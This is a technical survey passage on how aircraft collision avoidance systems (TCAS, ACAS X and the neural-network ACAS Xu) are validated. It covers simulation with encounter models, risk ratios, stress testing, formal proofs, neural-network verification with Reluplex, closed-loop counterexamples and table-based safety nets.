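An encounter model generates pairs of flight paths for the minute or so in which two aircraft come close. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to nine months of radar tracks from across the United States, covering more than 24 million flight hours. A filter picked out 393,077 encounters of the kind TCAS is supposed to resolve.

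These recordings are too few to test a good system directly. A system that fails in one encounter in 20,000 would fail only about 20 times in the whole set. The model is therefore used to generate new encounters with the same statistics as the recorded ones, usually using two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, such as altitude and speed, each with a table that lists the probability of each of its values, depending on the values of certain other variables.

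One network sets the starting positions and speeds. The computer draws an altitude layer with probability equal to its frequency in the radar data, then draws a speed from the table for that layer, because aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. It draws the remaining values in the same way to complete the starting state for both aircraft.

The other network moves the aircraft forward one step at a time. Suppose level aircraft in some layer began to climb once every 200 seconds, on average, in the radar data. The model would then start a climb with probability 0.005 each second, so about 22% of such aircraft would begin one within 50 seconds. Earlier models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter, while this one lets the climb rate and turn rate change at any moment.

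If air traffic control is in contact with the aircraft, the model samples the two paths jointly, because a controller's instructions make them depend on each other. For aircraft that fly visually without a controller, separate models sample the paths independently, and the paths are then combined.

### From encounters to a risk ratio

Espindle and colleagues ran each of 500,000 encounters several times. In one run, neither aircraft had TCAS, and both followed the paths the model had generated. In the others, one or both had it. The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds after an advisory, then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical rate. A second kind of pilot ignores the advisory.

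The simulation counts near mid-air collisions, which it can detect without knowing the shape of either aircraft. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of them would be an actual collision. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in a near mid-air collision. The risk ratio compares this figure with the result when the system is present:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

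For TCAS version 7.0, the risk ratio was 12.46% if only one aircraft had the system, and 1.61% if both had it and both pilots responded. The inverses of these ratios give the usual claim that TCAS reduces risk by a factor of about 8 with one aircraft equipped and about 62 with both. Version 7.1 lowered the ratios slightly, to 12.29% and 1.59%. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, the International Civil Aviation Organization limits the risk ratio of such systems to 18% against an unequipped intruder and 4% against an equipped one.

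The 1.59% includes 1.28% for unresolved near mid-air collisions, which would have happened anyway and which TCAS failed to prevent. The other 0.31% is for induced ones, which TCAS itself caused when the aircraft would have passed safely without any advisory. Analysts usually examine the induced ones more closely.

### How many encounters it takes

Suppose each simulated encounter ends in a near mid-air collision with probability p, independently of the others. For small p, the relative standard error of an estimate from n encounters is

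$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

An error of 10% requires np to be 100, so the simulation has to produce about a hundred failures, however rare they are, and n must be about 100/p. If p is 3 in 1,000, n is about 33,000 encounters. With TCAS on both aircraft, p is about 1 in 20,000 and n rises to 2 million. If p is one in a billion, n is 100 billion. If Espindle and colleagues had drawn their 500,000 encounters directly from the model, they could have expected about 25 near mid-air collisions between two equipped aircraft with responsive pilots, and an error of 20%.

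They used importance sampling instead, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then gives each one less weight. Take a simple case in which 1% of encounters are hard and the system fails in a tenth of those, but never in easy ones. The true failure probability is 0.001, so direct sampling needs about 100,000 runs. Now let the computer draw hard encounters half the time. They are 50 times too common, so each counts for 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 encounters are hard and about 100 of them fail. The estimate is

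$$\frac{100 \times 0.02}{2000} = 0.001,$$

with the same 10% error from a fiftieth of the runs.

The saving depends on knowing which encounters are hard. If the system also failed in one easy encounter in 2,000, the true probability would be about 0.0015. But about 60% of the time, the 1,000 easy runs would include no failures. The estimate would then stay near 0.001, a third too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. If one easy failure did occur, its weight of 1.98 would roughly double the estimate.

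The cross-entropy method chooses the sampling probabilities by trial. The computer might first draw 10,000 encounters directly, of which about 100 are hard, and keep the 500 in which the aircraft came closest. If all the hard encounters are among those 500, they make up 20% of the group, so the next round draws hard encounters 20% of the time. Later rounds repeat this, using weights to correct for the altered sampling. The method removes some guesswork but can still miss a type of failure that never appears in the early rounds.

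Comparing two systems takes fewer runs if both face the same encounters, because an unusually hard sample then affects both. This matters for differences as small as the one between versions 7.0 and 7.1.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Designers also want to see individual failures so that they can fix them. Adaptive stress testing searches for these directly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) apply it to a collision avoidance system. At each step the search chooses the random events, such as an intruder's sudden climb. It earns a reward for reaching a near mid-air collision, and a larger one if the events leading there were probable. Without this preference for probable events the results would be useless, because almost any system fails if an intruder behaves strangely enough.

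The search is a form of reinforcement learning called Monte Carlo tree search. It tries many sequences of events, records how well the runs that share each beginning turn out, and spends more of its later runs on the promising beginnings. It needs control of the random numbers that drive the simulator but not access to its internal state, so it can test the real software as a black box. A differential version runs two simulators side by side and searches for encounters in which the new system fails but the old one succeeds. Lee and colleagues used both versions on prototypes of ACAS X in encounters of two and three aircraft, with TCAS as the older system, and reported the failures to the development team.

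The search finds one likely path to failure, whose probability can be far lower than the total probability of failure. If the most likely path has a probability of one in ten million and 5,000 others are each half as likely, the total risk is about 2,500 times that of the path found. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe.

### How ACAS X went through validation

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team tuned the costs over fifteen months and nine versions of the table. The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure of safety, disruption and pilot acceptance. After each version, they simulated both systems, listed the weaknesses and adjusted the costs that caused them.

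The first version was already safer than TCAS, but it reversed its advisories nearly five times as often. In one encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. By the ninth version, reversals were about two-thirds less frequent than with TCAS. Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude, which pilots dislike, went from 54% more frequent than with TCAS to 53% less frequent.

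Two sets of flight tests, with 279 scripted encounters in all, followed the early simulations. The tests gave little direct evidence about risk, because the scripts kept the aircraft safely apart and, by the 3/N bound, even 279 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure probability was below about 1%. Katz and colleagues report that the team used the flights to check and correct the simulation tools, get feedback from pilots and find performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with the system in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. This operational evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn of nearby aircraft before any advisory, and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

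Meanwhile, the designers presented their results to the standards committees of RTCA and EUROCAE, whose members include regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Other organisations often test a proposed system themselves and bring their results to the same committees. Once the members agreed, RTCA and EUROCAE published the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, and the FAA issued TSO-C219, an order under which manufacturers can seek approval for their equipment.

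EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). The comparison used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL fitted its model to more than 12 million hours of European radar data, and Egis Avia in France and Lincoln Laboratory checked samples of the encounters on their own simulators. EUROCONTROL recommended that ACAS Xa be considered acceptable for European operations.

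| | Holland and colleagues, US | EUROCONTROL, Europe |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Ninth tuned version, 2013 | Revised ACAS Xa, 2022 |
| Safety compared with TCAS, pilots responding | Risk ratio of 1.48% against 3.60%, a fall of 59% | Safety benefit 16% to 24% greater |
| Safety when one pilot ignores advisories | Not given | Safety benefit 47% greater |
| Fall in alerts | 59% (50% in one passage) | About 60% |
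| Encounters used to count alerts | Over 100,000 recorded in 21 busy US terminal areas | Encounters from radar data and from the model |

The fall in alerts is the better supported result. The US recordings came from a programme that collects real TCAS advisories, so they were unlikely to include encounters in which only ACAS X would alert. This favours ACAS X, but EUROCONTROL's radar set included encounters in which either system alerted, and the reduction there was about the same.

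The safety gain looks less stable. The gap between 59% and 16–24% has several possible causes. The two studies tested different versions and may measure the gain slightly differently, and the US team had tuned the system on the same model it used for the final score.

### From simulated risk to real risk

Tuning and testing a system on one model can make it perform better in that model than in real flight. Holland and colleagues used millions of fresh random encounters, which reduces the risk of overfitting to a particular sample. This doesn't help if the model itself is wrong, since every encounter contains the same error. ACAS X has some protection because the encounter model is richer than the one used to calculate its table. The European assessment is a stronger check because it used other radar data, but EUROCONTROL based its model on the Lincoln Laboratory one, so if both leave out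 something important, their results can agree and still be wrong.

The figures for TCAS show clearly how much the choice of model matters. Espindle and colleagues compared their results with those from two earlier models. The earlier tests included only one of the two changes that make up version 7.1.

| Risk ratio of TCAS 7.1 | US model, 2008 | European model | Older US model |
|---|---|---|---|
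| Intruder has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% | 9.8% |
| Both have it, both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Both have it, one pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% | 7.7% |

Against an unequipped intruder, the same system would meet the international limit of 18% on two of the models but exceed it on the European one. Whether a change improves the result can also depend on the model. Moving from version 7.0 to 7.1 made the result for an unequipped intruder slightly worse on the older US model and slightly better on the other two.

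Part of the explanation is that aircraft climb and descend more in the European encounters. Between 60% and 75% of the aircraft in the US model fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one, and TCAS predicts an intruder's path less well when the intruder changes its vertical speed. In the US model, the risk ratio for version 7.0 was 10.81% against level intruders and 16.10% against the rest. Dividing one probability by another cancels errors in the encounter rate, which is useful because the US rate was seven times the European one, but it doesn't cancel errors in the mix of encounters.

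#### Traffic that the model leaves out

The 2008 model contains only pairs of aircraft, so it cannot simulate an avoidance manoeuvre that causes a conflict with a third aircraft. To examine that risk, Espindle and colleagues rebuilt real encounters near Boston with the surrounding traffic included. They found no new conflicts with other aircraft, but only 28 encounters were relevant to the change under study, and 19 of those had a third aircraft nearby.

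The exercise also tested the simulator on 518 real encounters in which TCAS had issued a certain type of advisory. In simulation, about half produced no advisory, and only about a quarter produced one that matched the original in both type and timing. The team had smoothed the radar tracks, which removes small movements that can trigger an advisory, and it expected a better match once it restored some variation. An average over many encounters can be accurate even if individual simulations are not, but the simulator had not been shown to reproduce individual events.

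Future traffic is harder to account for. EUROCONTROL states that its model does not explicitly include future operations, and it asks for in-service monitoring to cover the risks this leaves out.

#### Pilots who do not follow advice

The factor of 62 assumes that both pilots obey TCAS. According to the *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS expects, which reduces the benefit.

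The published ratios for version 7.1 allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose each pilot responds with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Both then respond in 81% of encounters, one in 18% and neither in 1%. If neither responds, TCAS changes nothing and the risk ratio is 100%. The overall figure is

$$0.81 \times 1.59\% + 0.18 \times 9.61\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 4.0\%.$$

The reduction in risk falls from a factor of about 63 to 25, and to about 12 at a response rate of 80%. These numbers depend on the assumption of independence, but they suggest that pilot behaviour matters far more than the differences between TCAS versions. EUROCONTROL's finding that ACAS X provides a 47% greater benefit when one pilot does not respond is therefore an important point in its favour.

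#### Averages that hide a bad region

A system with a risk ratio of 2% can still fail every time in one kind of encounter, as long as that kind accounts for no more than 2% of the near mid-air collisions that would happen without the system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* gives an example. For a hovering aircraft, advisories to change speed had a risk ratio of 20.9%, not far from the 17.2% for advisories to turn, but the failures of the speed advisories were concentrated in head-on and overtaking encounters. Slowing down only delays a collision with an aircraft that is coming straight at you.

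Breaking the results down can expose such regions. EUROCONTROL broke them down by altitude and found that TCAS was safer than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped, though the difference was a tenth or less of the overall gain. ACAS Xa also issued advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The missing advisories all involved aircraft that converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from their absence. Analysts can only break results down by features they think of, so adaptive stress testing is a useful addition because it can find bad regions that nobody had thought to define.

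#### Monitoring in service

TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an advisory, so ground stations can collect data on encounters in real traffic. European modelling in 2000 showed that TCAS 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse a bad advisory, a weakness that contributed to the Überlingen collision two years later. Monitoring later detected the same fault in real encounters. It also showed that when TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", an unexpectedly large number changed it in the wrong direction. A simulation that assumes pilots follow advisories could not have revealed this problem. Version 7.1 tells pilots to level off instead.

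Fixing a known fault can take years. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010), the two problems were discovered in 2000 and 2003, and the standard that corrected them dates from 2008. Holland and colleagues say that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it changed little. They expect tables to be quicker to revise. The production of nine versions in fifteen months supports this for tuning, but each new table still needs approval.

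Monitoring also can't confirm the risk ratio. Jets fly about 75 million hours a year, and at the present rate two of them would collide in mid-air about once every nine years. A system could become twice as dangerous and decades might pass before the accident record showed it. Analysts therefore have to judge the system by its advisories and by how pilots respond to them. They will miss encounters in which the system should have issued an advisory but didn't, unless they also search the radar data for aircraft that came too close.

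## Proving properties of tables and neural networks

Simulation and in-service monitoring only sample the situations an aircraft might meet, so both can miss a small region in which the advice is always wrong. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a region, but somebody has to state exactly what the proof should establish and what it may assume about the other aircraft.

### Regions where an advisory is safe

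Whether an entry in the ACAS X table is safe depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Checking the table directly would take at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Researchers can instead start by working out, without using the table, the situations in which following each advisory keeps the aircraft apart. They prove that this set of situations is correct, then check whether the table gives the advisory only in those situations.

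Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues did this in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). A hybrid system is a model that combines sudden decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. In their model, the intruder flies straight at constant horizontal and vertical speeds. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until reaching that rate, then climbs at least that fast.

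For an aircraft that has to pass above the intruder, the worst case is the slowest climb the advisory permits. Let v be its present vertical speed relative to the intruder, v_lo the speed it must reach and a the minimum acceleration. After t seconds it has climbed at least

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (v_{\text{lo}} - v)/a \\[4pt] v_{\text{lo}}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{\text{lo}} - v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

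The advisory is safe if this lowest path is more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and approach each other at 1,000 feet per second. The required climb rate is 25 feet per second and the minimum acceleration is about 8 feet per second squared, so the climbing aircraft gains 100 feet in 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the two start more than about 6,100 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, this distance rises to about 11,100 feet.

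Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with the version of ACAS X then under development, and reported cases in which its advice conflicted with their theorem. Such a conflict is a reason to check the table entry, but doesn't prove it wrong. Sometimes no advisory can prevent the collision. In other cases the advisory is a mild first step that the system can strengthen or reverse a few seconds later, so a region that requires the first advisory to work forever is too strict. The researchers therefore also defined "safeable" regions, in which the first advisory has to be safe only for a limited time, as long as some later advisory is then safe indefinitely. A safeable region resembles a recoverable set, with the later advisory as the backup.

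The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a strong one, since the other pilot may well react too. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced it with a two-player game. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a fixed limit, and the pilot of the protected aircraft does not learn of the changes. They proved that this pilot can still avoid a near mid-air collision if the aircraft can exceed the advisory's minimum acceleration by at least the intruder's limit. The aircraft needs half a g against an intruder capable of a quarter of g. A separate proof allows limited horizontal manoeuvres by the intruder, but they left combining these with safeable regions for future work.

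These theorems establish that the pilot has a winning strategy. They do not prove that every pilot who obeys the advisories is safe, because one who accelerates at only the minimum, a quarter of g, could still lose to a manoeuvring intruder. The theorems also apply only while the advisories stay inside the proved regions, so comparing the real table with those regions is a separate task.

### The ACAS Xu networks

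The problem with the table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, was its size. Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores for its turn advisories. Engineers reduced these to 120 million states with five scores each, which still took more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that older certified avionics would need something smaller than 120 megabytes.

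In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained one neural network to reproduce the table (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training minimises the average error in the scores, but the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. The team therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90–94% of the turn advisories, up from 72–74%. Over the whole table, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in roughly 2% of states.

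In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. A plausible reason the network did better than the table it copies is that its scores vary smoothly between grid points and sometimes trigger an alert a few seconds earlier. Between grid points, this table uses the scores of the nearest point, so its advice changes in jumps.

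The single network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so only one has to run for each state. The networks that later researchers analysed have six hidden layers of 50 units each (the 2018 paper gives 45), and the whole set takes up less than 3 megabytes.

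Splitting the network initially made it less safe. In 10 million encounters, the first set of 45 networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. One cause was the table's penalty for ending an alert too early, which switched on abruptly at the edge of certain regions. The networks smoothed over the jump and got the surrounding scores wrong. The team took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the networks' output with a short formula. After this and one other change to the training, the networks had 1.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, a negligible difference, but they reversed their advisories more often.

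### How Reluplex checks a network

Testing millions of encounters still leaves gaps between the tested inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used the 45 networks to show that a computer can check every input in a region. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and an output that should never occur there, and the solver searches for an input that produces that output. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

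The difficulty comes from the hidden units. Each is a ReLU, like the units in the neural barrier functions described earlier, and outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the solver knows which units are active (positive) and which are inactive (zero), the standard simplex method can solve the resulting linear equations quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

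A network with two units shows how a solver can avoid most of them. Let the input x lie between 0 and 4, and let

$$a = \max(0,\ x - 1), \qquad b = \max(0,\ x - 3), \qquad y = a - 2b.$$

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. Since a is at most 3 and b at least 0, simple bounds show only that y is at most 3, which isn't enough. The solver therefore splits on b:

- If b is inactive, x is at most 3. Then a is at most 2, and so is y.
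- If b is active, x is at least 3, so a must be active too. Then y = (x − 1) − 2(x − 3) = 5 − x, which is at most 2.

Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds for every x in the range. The bounds made it unnecessary for the solver to split on a.

Reluplex delays splitting as long as it can. It starts with the simplex method and lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every unit, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the rest. In a comparison on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved them all, Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solved three, and two general-purpose logic solvers solved none. The worst-case running time is still exponential,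 because the problem is NP-complete.

The team then checked ten more demanding properties. One is that if the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, and both are flying fast, then "clear of conflict" is never the network's best advisory. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, taking just under eight hours in total. Five other properties also held wherever the team tested them. Another held on 41 networks, but Reluplex timed out on four others.

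The properties that failed were more useful. One required the network, after a "weak left" advisory and with a large vertical separation, to either continue that advisory or end the alert. Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the table, which confirmed a fault suspected from simulations. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later classed this as acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

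Solvers now also handle other kinds of network, but the ACAS Xu set is still a common test. *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for verifying compressed networks, uses it alongside networks that read handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which often process images. The number of units alone doesn't determine whether a solver will finish. Reluplex ran out of time on a 300-unit network when the property covered the entire range of distances, angles and speeds, and the verifier that Henzinger and colleagues tested in 2025 did not finish on a network with only 128 units.

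### Why correct outputs can still lead to a collision

All ten are open-loop properties, meaning each concerns a single output of the network. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property because it depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

The proved property about an intruder straight ahead shows how large the difference can be. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet of each other in about 0.7 seconds. A strong turn, at three degrees per second, moves the aircraft roughly 12 feet sideways in that time. So although the network gives the correct advice in every situation the property covers, a near mid-air collision always follows if the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Useful advice would have to come much earlier, at distances the property doesn't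 cover.

A network's advice can also be correct at each step but fail as a sequence. For example, a network that alternated between a strong left and a strong right turn every second would satisfy any property that only requires it to advise a turn, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues were aware of this gap and proposed combining their method with Jeannin's. The hybrid-systems proof would establish which advisories are safe in each situation, and the network solver would prove that the network always picks one of them. The two methods are hard to combine, though, because, as Cleaveland and colleagues point out, these solvers need regions with linear boundaries, and the safe regions have curved ones.

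### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop is safe. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

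Their method rounds the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds before the network receives them. In the first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This makes the number of different inputs finite, so the computer can run the network on each one needed, without reasoning about the network's layers.

Next, they divide all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the computer works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, say, a weak left turn. It runs the networks on the rounded states in that earlier region and discards the states where the networks would have given different advice. Then it steps back another second. If every backward path runs out of states, no flight can end in that group of collisions. If a path reaches a point where the aircraft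 are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the computer has found a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision.

Going backwards saves work because the computer never examines the many flights that end harmlessly. The collisions it finds are in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay each one with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappears, they make the rounding finer and try again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that a rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

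It found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, a fast intruder came into range and the networks immediately advised the slow aircraft to turn, but the intruder still hit it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, but the range may not be the main problem. Even at the highest closing speed, the slowest permitted aircraft would have about 46 seconds before the intruder reached it. In a head-on approach, holding a strong turn for that long would take it more than 3,000 feet off the intruder's line.

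Another collision is more worrying. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In a risk ratio, this would be one induced collision set against the many that the system prevents.

A third collision happened after 159 seconds, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the bearing input jumps from −180 to +180 degrees although the intruder's real position hardly changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

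#### What they could prove

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they tried again with the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a large server. It covers every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so the result applies to few unmanned aircraft. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original networks.

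The proof also applies only to the system with rounding. A manufacturer could keep the rounding step in the finished product. Bak and Tran suggest this could make certification easier, because the network would then behave like a large lookup table. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly. Christensen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of HCAS networks with their reference tables, described in the next section, also relies on a finite list of inputs.

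An earlier closed-loop proof for a simplified system, Horizontal CAS, took 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. Bak and Tran proved their larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, using a server with 128 virtual processors. The older method is slower partly because it analyzes the networks' layers, but it can include sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's method leaves out.

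#### How serious the collisions are

Random simulation would have found some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 near mid-air collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, there was about one collision per 14 batches, or one in 21 million runs. The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. At equal altitude, none of the simulated collisions involved an aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

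The runs drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, unlike real traffic, so these counts are not accident rates. Nobody promised that the networks would prevent every collision, either. Regulators judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces risk, and the 2016 simulations had already shown that some near mid-air collisions remained. These points could excuse a collision that no advice would have prevented, but they are a weaker defence when the system steers the aircraft into danger even though the intruder flies straight and the sensors are perfect.

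Bak and Tran studied an early research prototype of the networks, so their result is little evidence about any finished version of ACAS Xu. They did not run the same encounters with the original table, so it is unclear whether the faults came from the compression or were already in the table. They also checked for collisions only once per second. The counterexamples still hold, but the safety proof could miss a brief violation between checks, and they say extending it to continuous time would require extra margins.

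### Proofs about real numbers, code with rounded ones

Most network proofs treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so the program on the aircraft differs slightly from the network in the proof. The order of the operations also affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to hold the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that run the same weights can therefore produce different scores, which can lead to different advisories when two are nearly tied.

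The solver has the same weakness. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. As a safeguard, the program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. The researchers say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee correctness.

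Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that the gap can cause failures in practice. Using image classifiers and a verifier that was supposed to be exact, they searched for images certified as safe from small changes, then found small changes that made the running network misclassify them. Such inputs are less likely to occur by accident than to be found by a deliberate search, but a proof is supposed to rule out failures in either case.

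Bak and Tran's approach avoids part of the problem because it runs the actual network, rounding errors included. The result applies to the aircraft only if the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs. The calculation of earlier positions also still uses rounded arithmetic. For solvers like Reluplex, engineers can calculate the largest possible rounding error and prove the property with a margin bigger than that. They would have to show, for example, that a turn beats "clear of conflict" by more than the possible error in their scores. No such margin exists near the boundary between two advisories, where the scores are almost equal, so the engineers have to show that either advisory would be safe.

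## Correcting a network with a stored table of exceptions

Bak and Tran could prove a version of the ACAS Xu networks safe because rounding had reduced the possible inputs to a finite list. Engineers can also use a finite list more directly, by comparing the network with the table it replaces, input by input, and storing the table's answer wherever the two might differ. The stored answers form a safety net. In flight, the computer checks it first and runs the network only if the current input isn't there.

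This restores part of the chain of evidence that trained weights break, because each table entry is a requirement for what the network should advise for one input. Matching the whole table therefore amounts to passing a test for every requirement. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents a certification argument for ACAS Xu based on a standard then in draft.

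### Checking every box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for ACAS Xu's turn advisories. The method uses the table's grid to divide the inputs into boxes. One box might contain every situation in which the intruder is 5,000 to 6,000 feet away, within a certain range of bearings and headings. A verification program computes which advisories the network could give anywhere in each box. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the box's corners. For example, if the table gives "weak left" at every corner, the network must give "weak left" throughout the box. If a box fails, its table entries go into the safety net.

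The team first used DeepPoly, a fast program that overestimates what the network can output, so it can prove agreement but not disagreement. The slower solvers Reluplex and Planet then checked the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. Any box that no program can settle also goes into the safety net, so incomplete verification uses more memory but does not make the advice wrong.

The study covered only a small part of the problem. It fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that they had already lost vertical separation. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. A later version of the tables has 12 speeds, and so 11 intervals, for each aircraft. Including all the speed intervals would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 37 million.

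Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Their safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, and their networks 122 and 218 megabytes. The network sizes are hard to explain, because a network with six hidden layers of 50 units has about 13,000 weights and needs only 53 kilobytes.

### Checking every grid point

*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) proposed a safety net that stores single points instead of boxes. Christensen and colleagues used HCAS and its companion VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the network's advisory was wrong. A poor network therefore makes the system larger but not less accurate. In August 2026, a German Aerospace Center team followed up with a study of how the network's design affects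 the total size.

They compared 120 designs and trained each one five times for every part of the two systems. The designs had two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 units and used one of three rules for turning a unit's weighted sum into its output. The best designs had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units, and the simple ReLU rule worked better than the two newer ones.

The training target mattered more. Training the network to reproduce the table's scores left at least ten times as many exceptions, at the median, as training it to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest. The 2021 study found scores to be the better target, but it tried the alternative on only one design.

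The table gives the results for the final systems. Its last row is a calculation for comparison and does not come from the study. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a megabyte.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers and units | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
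| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
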